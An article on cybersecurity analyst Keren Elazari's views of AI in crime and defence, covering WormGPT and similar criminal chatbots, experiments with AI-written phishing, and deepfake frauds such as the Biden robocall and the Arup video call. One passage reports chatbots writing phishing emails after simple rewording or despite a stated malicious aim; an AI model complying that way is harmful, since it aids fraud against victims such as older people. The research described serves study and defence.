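# Keren Elazari on AI in cyberattacks and cyber defence

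## Who Keren Elazari is and how AI entered her work

Keren Elazari (born 1981) is an Israeli cybersecurity analyst, public speaker and senior researcher at Tel Aviv University's Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center. She is best known for a 2014 TED talk in defence of hackers, and she calls herself a "friendly hacker", meaning someone who looks for security flaws to get them fixed. In recent years her main subject has been artificial intelligence, as a tool both for criminals and for the people who defend computer systems against them.

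She grew up in Tel Aviv and was about twelve when commercial internet access came to Israel in 1993. In a podcast interview, MIT Technology Review's *Keren Elazari on the importance of hackers* (2019), she describes learning English in chat rooms, where nobody knew they were typing to a 13-year-old girl. In 1995 she saw the film *Hackers*, in which Angelina Jolie plays a high-school hacker and the teenagers are the heroes. She was already hacking in a small way. In her TED talk, *Hackers* (2014), she describes copying a scrap of web code she did not understand to get into a password-protected site.

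When the army drafted her, she told the recruiting officer that she wanted to be a hacker, and he sent her to the communications security department of military intelligence. She told Intel's security podcast in late 2021 that before her service she had been much better at breaking systems than at building secure ones, and that the army made her practise both. She later took a first degree in the history and philosophy of science and a master's in security studies, and went into consulting.

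Elazari watches what attackers do and explains it to people who run organisations. She does not present herself as an engineer. In The CyberWire's *Keren Elazari on the Hacker Mindset* (2024), another podcast interview, she says that she is not a great programmer and that her code "mostly just broke things". In SIX's *Keren Elazari*, an interview with the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, she describes herself as, "strictly speaking", a former hacker.

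She also co-founded BSidesTLV, a volunteer-run conference that has met in Tel Aviv since 2016 and gives security researchers a non-commercial place to present their work. Her professional network for women in cybersecurity, Leading Cyber Ladies, had more than 3,000 members by early 2024. She estimated then that she spent about 30% of her time on such non-profit work.

### Hackers as an immune system

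Much of what Elazari says about AI goes back to the argument of her TED talk. Software and devices contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code or configuration that an attacker can use. The companies responsible often do not know about them, or know and do nothing. Elazari argued that hackers cannot leave a broken thing alone. They "either exploit it or try and change it", and either way somebody has to fix it. In her view, this makes the internet stronger, much as an infection can strengthen the body. She also acknowledged the harm hackers do. "Sometimes they make us sick," she said, and she put the losses from fraud, malware and identity theft at billions of dollars a year.

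Her clearest example involved wireless routers. Kyle Lovett, a security researcher, found that anyone could connect to certain models over the internet without a password and download files from the hard drives plugged into them. He told the manufacturer, which ignored him. Then a group of hackers used the flaw to get into people's files, took nothing, and left a note explaining how to close the hole. The company fixed its product. Elazari acknowledged that the group had broken the law.

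The story supports her main point, since a break-in worked after a polite report had failed. But the people whose files the group opened had never agreed to a test, and another group with the same knowledge could have stolen everything on the drives. A few such cases also cannot show how often exposure leads to repair rather than theft.

In 2014 Elazari counted nearly all hackers as part of the internet's immune system. She included Anonymous, the loose movement of political hackers, and Telecomix, a group that opened 300 old dial-up lines to Egyptians after Hosni Mubarak's government cut the country's internet connection in January 2011. She also spoke of the Syrian Electronic Army, hackers loyal to the Assad government, who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported an attack on the White House, after which the Dow Jones index fell. She told this story to show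 that one man's hero is another's villain. It is also an early example of an attack that works because people trust the apparent source, a subject she returned to when AI arrived.

Her later versions of the argument are narrower. In 2019 she told MIT Technology Review that people who use hacking skills for organised crime "should be called cybercriminals", and she now described the immune system as friendly hackers working through legal channels. In an undated interview with Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, she compared them to the friendly bacteria in the human body, which do good overall without any coordination. This version is easier to defend, but it leaves open what a friendly hacker should do when a company does not listen, as happened with the routers.

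Other people have found their own examples. Duke AI Health's *We Should Agree That Hackers Are the Immune System of the Internet* cites Marcus Hutchins, whose kill switch greatly slowed the spread of WannaCry, a piece of ransomware. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals then demand money to unlock them.)

### Bug bounties

The legal channel she has in mind is the bug bounty, in which an organisation invites outsiders to examine its website, app or car and rewards hackers who report vulnerabilities. The reward is usually money, but United Airlines paid in air miles, and Tesla gave its best finders a "challenge coin", of which Elazari said only 20 existed in 2019. Microsoft once hired a Las Vegas club for researchers who had reported flaws to the company. Hackers also compete for places on leader boards. The US Department of Defense has run a bug bounty programme called Hack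 the Pentagon.

Smaller organisations can use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd as go-betweens. Elazari also recommends a cheaper option, a security.txt file on the organisation's website that tells well-meaning strangers whom to contact about a flaw.

Elazari studied bug bounties in her own research project at Tel Aviv University. She told Intel that the schemes uncover many serious vulnerabilities for the money companies pay out, and that both sides gain in reputation. In 2019 she said they work best on products that are already public-facing. She answers the worry that bounties invite criminals by saying that criminals do not wait for an invitation. That seems right, but it does not help an organisation that lacks the staff to deal with the reports.

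In her TED talk, Elazari gave an example of how a bounty scheme can go wrong. Khalil, a Palestinian hacker, tried to report a privacy flaw through Facebook's programme. After some miscommunication, the company did not acknowledge his report, so he used the flaw to post on Mark Zuckerberg's page. Facebook fixed the flaw but refused him the bounty, and other hackers raised more than $13,000 for him.

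In 2019 Elazari said that more than 100,000 friendly hackers had registered with the platforms. By late 2021 she was speaking of a million, based on the platforms' own figures. Not everyone who registers regularly finds flaws, and a platform that sells access to hackers has an incentive to quote the larger number.

### When AI arrived

For most of her public career, Elazari hardly mentioned AI. It does not come up in *A Human To Know* (2017), an interview by the Washington think tank New America. Asked about the most significant threats, she first named the concentration of power in a few technology companies and cloud providers, which she feared would split the world between the United States and China. She then named the shortage of skilled security workers, which she thought the industry could not fix without recruiting women. She also said that cybersecurity was about safeguarding a way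 of life rather than protecting secrets.

Her other talks and articles from those years fit the same pattern. Her *Scientific American* article *How Cybersecurity Became Your Problem* (2015) was subtitled "Stop counting on others to protect you". She returned to the immune-system argument in a 2018 talk, also called *Hackers*, at the hacker conference THOTCON. Her abstract mentions self-driving cars, webcams, medical devices and the manipulation of political campaigns. She made short remarks on AI in 2018 and 2019, and in January 2020 she wrote in WIRED UK about security in the home. In an interview with the security writer Kimberly Crawley, she also listed the *Financial Times* among her outlets but named no article, so the interview doesn't show whether she took up AI earlier.

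The pandemic changed what Elazari spoke about, but her subject was still not AI. Sally Adam's *Ready to take the red pill?* recaps a talk Elazari gave at a 2020 summit held by the security company Sophos. She spoke of a "cybercriminal renaissance", with criminals sending emails that imitated the US State Department and the British government. These emails were phishing, in which a message poses as coming from a trusted sender to obtain a password, a payment or a click. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means getting into a system or an account by deceiving a person instead of breaking the technology. Elazari also cited a survey of remote employees in which 77% used insecure personal devices to reach their employers' systems, and nearly all reused passwords.

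In the Silicon Republic interview, Elazari similarly said that homes were filling up with connected devices whose software nobody updated, and that people reused passwords because companies insisted on complicated ones. She said passwords "really belong in the 20th century", but if people had to use them, she preferred long phrases. When the hosts of Intel's podcast asked her in late 2021 for a trend that had surprised her, she chose criminals' attacks on hospitals during the pandemic.

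OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write messages, answer questions and produce code. When Elazari spoke to The CyberWire in March 2024, much of the conversation involved AI. She discussed deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made with AI to imitate a real person, and security teams' use of language models. She called criminals' own models, such as WormGPT, her "latest area of research".

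Some of the change came from her interviewers. Her host, Ann Johnson of Microsoft, raised generative AI, remarking that no conversation could do without it. But Elazari had already mentioned fake videos, and she brought up the criminal models when Johnson asked what she was working on.

AI also fitted an idea she already had, "malicious innovation", which is her phrase for criminals' invention of new techniques, tools and business models. In 2019 her example was cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. On the business side, she told Silicon Republic that ransomware developers had begun to offer their software to other criminals as a service. A talk abstract in *Keren Elazari*, from her American speakers' bureau Leading Authorities, adds AI to the list, along with "adversarial machine learning", a term for ways of fooling or corrupting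 AI models. The abstract also applies her TED argument to those models, describing friendly hackers who find the "bugs" in them.

By October 2026, all five talks on her page at Premium Speakers, another bureau, concerned AI. Four had AI in the title, and the fifth dealt with attacks through AI coding assistants. Earlier that year she told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that as people let AI build more of their technology, the world will need "more human hackers who can understand what that technology does". She added that she was not scared of AI.

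### Her own words and other people's

Most of this comes from talks and interviews, which are not equally good evidence of what she thinks. The transcripts are the best evidence, even with their errors. Intel's misspells her surname and says she teaches at "Lachman University", apparently Reichman University. New America printed an edited version of its conversation. Adam's recap mixes quotations from Elazari with Adam's own summary, and an editor's note adds Sophos to the talk's list of well-known companies that run bug bounties.

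National Speakers' *Keren Elazari* has two descriptions of what looks like the same talk on AI. One promises "chilling examples" of malicious innovation, while the other says she accentuates the positive and looks forward to a "harmonious interplay" between AI and security. She may well hold both views, but speakers' bureaus write to sell bookings, and a copywriter could as easily have chosen the tone. Premium Speakers puts some of its abstracts in the first person, which brings them closer to her voice but doesn't prove she wrote them.

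Many of her hosts also have a commercial interest. Sophos, Microsoft, Abnormal and Drata have all given her a platform, and all four sell security products. Elazari advises technology vendors and start-ups. Neither she nor her hosts therefore had much reason to play down a threat, though that doesn't make her wrong about one.

The dates of Elazari's statements also matter for judging her forecasts. In 2019 she said that ransomware had been "super trendy" in the previous two years but was no longer so profitable, because more victims were refusing to pay, and that criminals had found cryptojacking much more lucrative. In late 2021 she called ransomware probably the most lucrative form of cybercrime and said that its rise had not surprised her. Both descriptions may have been accurate at the time, but a reader who saw only the second would think her a better forecaster than she was. In the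 Silicon Republic interview, she predicted that the world would have ten times as many digital devices as people within two or three years, but the interview is undated, so it is unclear which years she meant.

Keren Elazari does not appear to have published research on AI. Her university project was about bug bounties, and the publications section of her website features *Women in Tech*, a 2016 careers book to which she contributed a chapter about her own experience. She has presented her work on WormGPT and similar models in interviews and talks, but seems not to have released a paper or data set that other researchers could check.

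## Criminal language models and AI-written phishing

Elazari mostly describes criminals using AI to make old attacks quicker and cheaper. Her fullest account comes from a 2024 webinar for Drata. The company's recap, *The Future of Cybersecurity* by Shera Brady (2024), says that criminals still rely on phishing, stolen passwords and direct attacks on remote-access equipment, all now "supercharged" by AI. Brady describes deepfakes, however, as an entirely new method of deception. Because the wording is Brady's, it is hard to tell how firmly Elazari distinguishes old methods from new ones.

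### Old methods with AI added

A gang can write one phishing email and have a language model translate and adapt it for each country, so clumsy grammar no longer gives the scam away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fake job offers and romance scams whose operators used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers.

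Asaf Cidon, a computer scientist at Columbia University, studied millions of fraudulent emails that customers of the security company Barracuda Networks received between early 2022 and April 2025. In Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026), he says that criminals were using AI mainly to improve their writing, and that his team found no entirely new tricks. He suspected that this had changed by the time of the interview. By the team's conservative estimate, language models wrote about 51% of the spam in its sample by April 2025, but only about 14% of the emails used for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

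The recap gives less detail about stolen passwords. It lists harvesting (collecting passwords, for instance with fake login pages), stuffing (trying passwords leaked from one service on many others) and cracking (working out a password from its scrambled form). All three are older than language models, and ordinary software already handles most of the repetition. Brady says AI makes them more effective but doesn't explain how or give any figures.

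She also writes that AI can search networks for vulnerabilities and that some AI programs write malware themselves. BigSpeak's *Why You Need to Adapt Your Cybersecurity*, a summary of Elazari's views from another speakers' bureau, adds product names. It says that WormGPT writes malware and PredatorAI offers software for attacking cloud and web applications.

There is now good evidence that criminals use AI for malware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of them used AI to write malware, while the use of AI for phishing lures fell by 8.6%. The firm thinks criminals have moved on to more serious uses. But because the sample only covers accounts banned for cyber misuse, it may include few fraudsters who only used AI to write persuasive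 messages.

Phishing as a service, the last item in the recap, doesn't require AI. Criminals rent out phishing tools, templates or whole operations to people who lack the skill to build their own. It is malicious innovation in Elazari's sense, though the innovation is in the business model.

### WormGPT

WormGPT was a chatbot that its maker sold on a hacking forum in mid-2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Daniel Kelley, a reformed criminal hacker working with the security company SlashNext, exposed it that July in *WormGPT* (2023). He had asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. Krebs on Security (2023), an investigative news site, quotes him calling the result "remarkably persuasive", but one of the site's readers commented that the email had pretty much all the usual red flags. SlashNext ended Kelley's post with an offer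 to demonstrate its product against such emails.

Krebs on Security traced WormGPT to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He said that about 200 customers had paid for it and that it ran on GPT-J, a small language model released openly by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. He claimed that it had an unusually large data set, but also said that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI". *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that the service closed on 8 August 2023, the day the Krebs article appeared, and that its makers blamed the publicity. According to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, a rival called FraudGPT had surfaced two weeks earlier.

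Elazari's known statements about WormGPT all seem to come after it closed. About a year after ChatGPT's release, she gave the closing keynote at Vision 2024, an event run by the email security company Abnormal AI. In its description, *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Promise of Tomorrow*, the company promised to explain why WormGPT and similar models "will be a cause for (major) concern in 2024". In March 2024, describing her research to The CyberWire, she still spoke of WormGPT as "out there". BigSpeak's summary, which says that hackers can "now" go to websites like WormGPT, is undated but must be even later, because it cites losses for the whole of 2024.

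By then, other people were using the notorious WormGPT name for their own products. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two chatbots that criminals had advertised as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025. He concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models. One chatbot ran on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, and the other on Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

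In late 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two more tools, WormGPT 4 and the free KawaiiGPT. Both wrote phishing messages and simple malicious code in its tests. WormGPT 4's makers do not reveal which model they use, and KawaiiGPT's makers claimed about 500 registered users. Unit 42 considers the tools dangerous because they require little skill, which is the best argument for taking them seriously. A beginner may well pay for something that works immediately, even if an expert could build the same thing for free.

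But beginners can also use ordinary chatbots. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that Meta AI wrote a phishing email without objection, even though the request stated its malicious purpose. The researchers sent emails written by mainstream chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California and tracked who opened the links. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had earlier found, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), that most models refused an open request for phishing but complied after simple rewording. Stricter refusals would not easily solve this, because a good phishing email can differ from an honest one only in the sender's intention.

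The keynote was right that criminals would use generative AI, but it overemphasised models made for crime. There is little sign that these models gave criminals abilities they could not get elsewhere.

### What the AI companies see

Reports from the large AI companies mostly support Elazari's view that criminals add AI to what they already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people whose accounts the company banned were building AI into their existing methods rather than inventing new ones. Among them was an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) similarly reported that in late 2025 AI made attackers more productive at researching targets, social engineering and writing malware.

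In June 2025, CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* noted that US intelligence agencies did not yet see AI as a game changer for hackers working for Russia, China or Iran. OpenAI and Google said the same. That assessment quickly became outdated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and CyberScoop summarised it as showing that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. If a lone criminal can now do what used to take a government team, "old attacks, only faster" understates the change, even if each technique is familiar.

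However, each company sees only the misuse of its own models. A careful criminal may prefer to run an open model on a private computer, where no company can ban them. The reports could therefore miss much of the market for criminal language models, and Cidon points out that there are no reliable public statistics on cybercrime trends.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

The recap says that AI makes phishing more convincing, and researchers have tested this by sending people harmless imitations and counting the clicks. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

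| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

The AI emails cost about four cents each. Their tie with the experts' emails is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had about 25 people, so one person changes a group's result by four percentage points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, inviting students to join research projects, while the AI searched for each person online and wrote to them individually.

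A much larger experiment followed at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees as part of the university's regular phishing training. They looked up each email address online, then used open models on their own hardware to turn the results into a profile and a personal email. Of the 3,310 people sent these personal emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 4.1% for a generic email written by a human and 3.7% for a generic one written by AI. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personal emails by hand from the same information, and 24.2% of recipients clicked.

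In this experiment, AI was no better than a person at writing a generic email, and worse at writing a personal one. Its advantage was researching thousands of people for about three cents each. This doesn't quite match the recap, which emphasizes translation. Newer models might narrow the gap with the human writer, since the researchers used small models and got better profiles from ChatGPT in a brief trial.

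Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it nearly triples the click rate. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none, and people without such information clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to six small groups who had public information. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation raised clicks by roughly 70%.

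The employees with the longest online profiles were the least likely to click on a personalised phishing email. Czybik and colleagues think that the models wrote vaguer messages when they had more material, and that the personal details got lost.

The click rates in Braunschweig were far below those in Heiding and colleagues' study, probably in part because the employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. The American volunteers in Heiding's study had signed up to receive emails, and neither study's click rates can be used to predict how well a criminal would do.

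*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured people's impressions of emails instead of their clicks. Participants found AI-written emails based on public social media data more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. Personalisation mattered here too, as it was weak in seven of the ten AI emails that participants found most suspicious, but in only two of the ten they found least suspicious.

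### "10 times faster"

Brady writes that AI-written phishing is "10 times faster and harder to detect". She gives no source for the number and doesn't say what the speed refers to.

Two later measurements come close to a tenfold speedup. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand, but only 2 minutes and 41 seconds to check and correct the AI's work, more than 12 times as fast. They timed the manual version on just four people. In Braunschweig the AI took about 45 seconds per email and the human seven minutes, a ratio of about nine, but the researchers had set the seven-minute limit themselves. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess for preparing a personal email. That estimate doesn't cover the length of a whole attack, and neither team timed translation, which Brady was discussing.

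The evidence on detection is mixed. In a test, Braunschweig's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but human-written phishing was hard to filter too. Heiding and colleagues had more success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that had written their phishing emails. It caught 97.25% of 363 phishing messages and raised no false alarms, but they gave it only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often it would block real mail in an office.

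### Elazari's remedy

Elazari told The CyberWire that the industry should stop calling employees the weakest link and treat them as the first line of defence, since they receive the emails. Her favourite example is a weekly "Phish Bowl", which she had seen succeed at a couple of smaller organisations. Employees send in suspicious emails, and whoever has caught the most convincing fake wins a prize. The contest needs little technology beyond an address for the reports. In February 2026 she made a broader version of the argument to The Jerusalem Post, calling for a "digital self-defense" curriculum for Israelis of all ages.

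She offered no figures for the contests. Czybik and colleagues cite some studies in which phishing training worked and others in which it had little effect. At their own test site, about 4% of recipients clicked on the new generic emails, down from 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises in 2024. The drop may mean that employees were learning, or only that more of them were on holiday. But one in ten clicked on a personalised email within weeks of a briefing that included training material. People can learn to recognise the usual password-reset scam and still fall for an invitation that mentions their own work.

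One advantage of a Phish Bowl over ordinary training is that it produces reports. The Braunschweig researchers noted that a filter could have caught their campaign by its sender names. An employee who quickly reports one such email may allow the security team to block the rest. But the contest cannot show how many phishing emails went unnoticed, so a company would still have to test its staff to know whether they are improving.

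Elazari's main technical advice is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. She prefers an authenticator app, a security token or a fingerprint or face scan to a code sent by text message. Criminals can get texted codes, for example by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. She called the data on preventing account takeovers "pretty clear cut", though she cited none. Cidon gives the same advice and also suggests a hardware token. Czybik and colleagues consider technical controls, including multi-factor authentication, more reliable than training, because some people will always click.

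Among her alternatives to text messages, a modern hardware key is stronger than an app. A fake login page can collect an app's code as easily as a password, but the key checks the site's address and won't work on the wrong one. No form of multi-factor authentication would have stopped the scam that Kelley tried on WormGPT. An employee who believes a fake invoice will pay it from a properly secured account, unless somebody first calls the supplier on a number the company already has.

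## Faked voices and video in fraud and elections

In March 2024 Elazari told The CyberWire that many of the threats she was watching were "attacks on trust", whether they used a phishing email, a fake video or an app that claims to show voters their polling station. A fake invoice, for example, works because an employee trusts the person who seems to have sent it. She said the stakes were especially high in 2024 because two or three billion people would be voting that year and could lose trust in the democratic system. Champions Speakers, one of her speaking bureaus, offers a talk by her on fake news and disinformation called *Hijacking Democracies*.

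Her host, Ann Johnson, asked her to compare fake video with fake audio. Elazari replied that it hardly mattered whether the fakes were perfect, because they were "already fooling people". She worried more about detection tools, which she thought were immature and not widely used. People had learned to install antivirus software, she said, and would now need a similar extra step to filter calls and videos. She found audio "somewhat scarier" than video, because a phone call reaches people who never look at TikTok or Facebook.

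### The New Hampshire robocall

Johnson's example was a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording, sent before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024. She said it had given voters the wrong date, and Elazari did not correct her. But the script is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) with which the FCC, the US communications regulator, fined the man responsible, and it shows that an imitation of President Biden's voice correctly told Democrats the primary was "this coming Tuesday". The voice then urged them to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would stop them voting in November.

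Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on a Saturday morning he emailed it to a street magician he knew. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions of the recording, made with ElevenLabs voice software. He received $150. On Sunday evening a robocall company placed 9,581 calls. Kramer had told the company to display the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden, because he thought people were more likely to answer a local call.

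Kramer admitted organising the calls but said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In his defence, Kramer called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). His lawyers added that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the recording never gave his name.

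Outside the criminal court, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay any of it. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC's case against Kramer was based on the false phone number, which would have been illegal whatever voice the recording used.

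It is unclear whether the call kept anyone at home. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the three voters who sued all realised that it was not Biden, and all of them voted. However, people who sue over a robocall are not typical voters. By the day before the primary, the White House had confirmed that the call was fake, and Biden won on write-in votes.

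The incident partly supports what Elazari said about audio. Kramer could pick likely Democratic voters from a list and reach them at home, regardless of what they did online. But he relied on the list and the false number as well as the cloned voice. A human impressionist could have read the same script, so AI mainly made the recording quick and cheap to produce.

### Other deepfakes in the 2024 elections

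Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined a larger set of cases, from a database compiled by WIRED, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the other half, they argued that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. They cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, in which "cheap fakes" such as misleadingly edited or captioned footage were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

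Such counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed, and a private phone call is easier to miss than a public video. They also don't measure how many people believed a fake. Still, they suggest that AI was a small part of the problem in 2024. That is compatible with Elazari's warning, which covered phishing and fake apps as well as deepfakes. She also told The CyberWire that manipulated media had reached a very broad audience in Israel after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but she gave no examples and did not say how much of it involved AI.

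### The Hong Kong video call

The evidence is better for her view that imperfect fakes are good enough. In January 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from his company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with people who appeared to be the CFO and other colleagues. He then transferred HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 payments, and learned of the fraud only when he checked with head office. That May, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reported that the company was Arup, a design and engineering firm. The South China Morning Post reported that the money went to five bank accounts over a week.

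The police believed that the criminals had prepared a recording for the call from public videos and audio, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The criminals did not interact with the employee during the call. They ended the meeting on some pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. Brady's recap of Elazari's 2024 webinar wrongly implies that the call was live, saying that the fraudster trained an AI program on videos of the staff, "allowing them to appear real during the Zoom call".

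It is also unclear how much of the video was fake. Baron Chan, a senior police officer quoted by Tech Monitor, believed the fraudster had downloaded videos and used AI "to add fake voices", but Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake images as well as voices. The mistake about the live call may be Brady's rather than Elazari's, but the government had published its account almost three months before the recap appeared.

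The correction strengthens Elazari's argument. If the police were right, the criminals took $25.6 million with a video that could not have answered questions. The correction also weakens Brady's description of deepfakes as an entirely new method, because the fraud was otherwise an ordinary business email compromise. The criminals used the video when the employee had begun to doubt the message.

Criminals who use deepfakes may no longer need to avoid live conversation. Cidon, the Columbia computer scientist, told Columbia Magazine in February 2026 that anyone could now turn a short clip of a person into a realistic deepfake and use it to talk to that person's family or colleagues in real time. He said the technology "wasn't very good" a few months earlier. He expected criminals to try it first on companies, where one success can pay for a lot of preparation.

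A recent American case fits that expectation. In November 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men over an international fraud that allegedly took more than $129 million from businesses. According to Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026), employees with authority to move money allegedly received messages from a fake chief executive, sometimes through a signature service such as DocuSign, followed by phone or video calls with an AI-generated voice and in some cases an AI-generated face. The fake executive referred them to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a well-known firm. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the three men were arrested in Europe and are awaiting extradition, so no court has yet tested the allegations.

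### Synthetic identities

The recap also says that synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details, are becoming "a hot commodity" in criminal marketplaces. Buyers can use them to run financial scams or get past security checks. Brady gives no prices or numbers.

Two police cases support the claim about getting past security checks but provide little evidence of a market in invented identities, because the suspects allegedly posed as real people. In August 2023 the Hong Kong police broke up a group that had allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans totalling HK$200,000. In June 2026 Israeli police arrested a 20-year-old on suspicion of using AI agents to impersonate dozens of people, open bank accounts and obtain credit cards, according to Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using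 AI agents* (2026).

*'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports growing interest in renting deepfake tools, which would be a typical malicious innovation. This talk among criminals is some evidence of a market for deepfakes, but it is much weaker than evidence that they use such a service.

### How much money is involved

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), it received 22,364 complaints of such fraud, with losses of $893 million. Phone scammers often target people over 60, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, says older adults lost $352 million of this, or about 39%.

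| Type of crime, 2025 | Reported losses | Linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cyber-enabled crime | nearly $21 billion | $893 million | about 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | about 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |

These figures cover every use of AI, including written messages and fake profiles, so the losses from deepfakes alone must be lower. They offer little support for the idea that audio is the greater danger. PPC Land reports that "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency, accounted for just over $5 million. Investment fraud, in which criminals can use fake videos of well-known people to attract money, cost victims far more.

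But victims can only report the use of AI if they know about it, and a good voice clone leaves nothing to examine afterwards. The FBI said its totals might be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes. The figure for AI-assisted business email compromise looks especially doubtful, because Arup alone lost almost as much in a week as all American companies reportedly lost to it in 2025. Either a few very large cases make up most of the losses, or many companies don't know that the voice on the phone was fake.

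### Can people or software recognise a fake?

People are not good at recognising cloned voices. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, participants who heard a real voice and its clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI-generated voices as fake only about 60% of the time. The participants were listening for fakes, but an employee taking a call from the boss usually isn't. According to GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, even Farid, who studies manipulated media, has trouble telling his own voice from a clone.

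Detection software also struggles with fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025), collected fakes that people had circulated in 2024 and tested openly available detectors on them. A standard measure of accuracy fell by about half for video and audio compared with older tests. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. This supports Elazari's complaint that the technology was immature, at least when she made it.

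The robocall supports her complaint about adoption. The security company Pindrop analysed the recording and traced it to ElevenLabs' software, so a useful tool already existed in early 2024, but no one was using it to check the calls before voters answered.

Putting a detector on every phone line would produce mostly false alarms, a problem that antivirus software faces less often. If one call in 10,000 is fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls would raise about 100 false alarms for each fake it caught, and most people would soon ignore it. A bank could use the same detector more successfully on the few calls that request a large transfer.

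In the same interview, Elazari was more hopeful about using AI to detect AI. She said algorithms had become much better at telling one person from another. That helps against an ordinary impostor, but a clone is made to pass as a particular person. Cidon suggests a detector should also consider the number a call comes from and whether the caller is pressing for money. He thinks such tools could take a few years, partly because companies must be able to afford to run them on every call.

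### Digital self-defence

By February 2026 Elazari was speaking about harassment as well as fraud. She told The Jerusalem Post that technology-enabled harassment had existed for over a decade but had "now been democratized", because so many people had the tools to find personal information or spread fake news. She was speaking of technology in general, and the newspaper's example, an Iran-linked group that published the personal details of Israeli scientists and engineers, does not require AI. Kramer's $150 recording better illustrates what AI has added.

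Elazari's remedy was the digital self-defence curriculum, which would teach people "to understand what's fake, what's real", and what they should share. She had just seen a class in Vienna teaching eight elderly people to use Google Search. She wanted young people to become "guardians of the cyber realm" who teach their elders, but admitted that the skills were not easy to develop.

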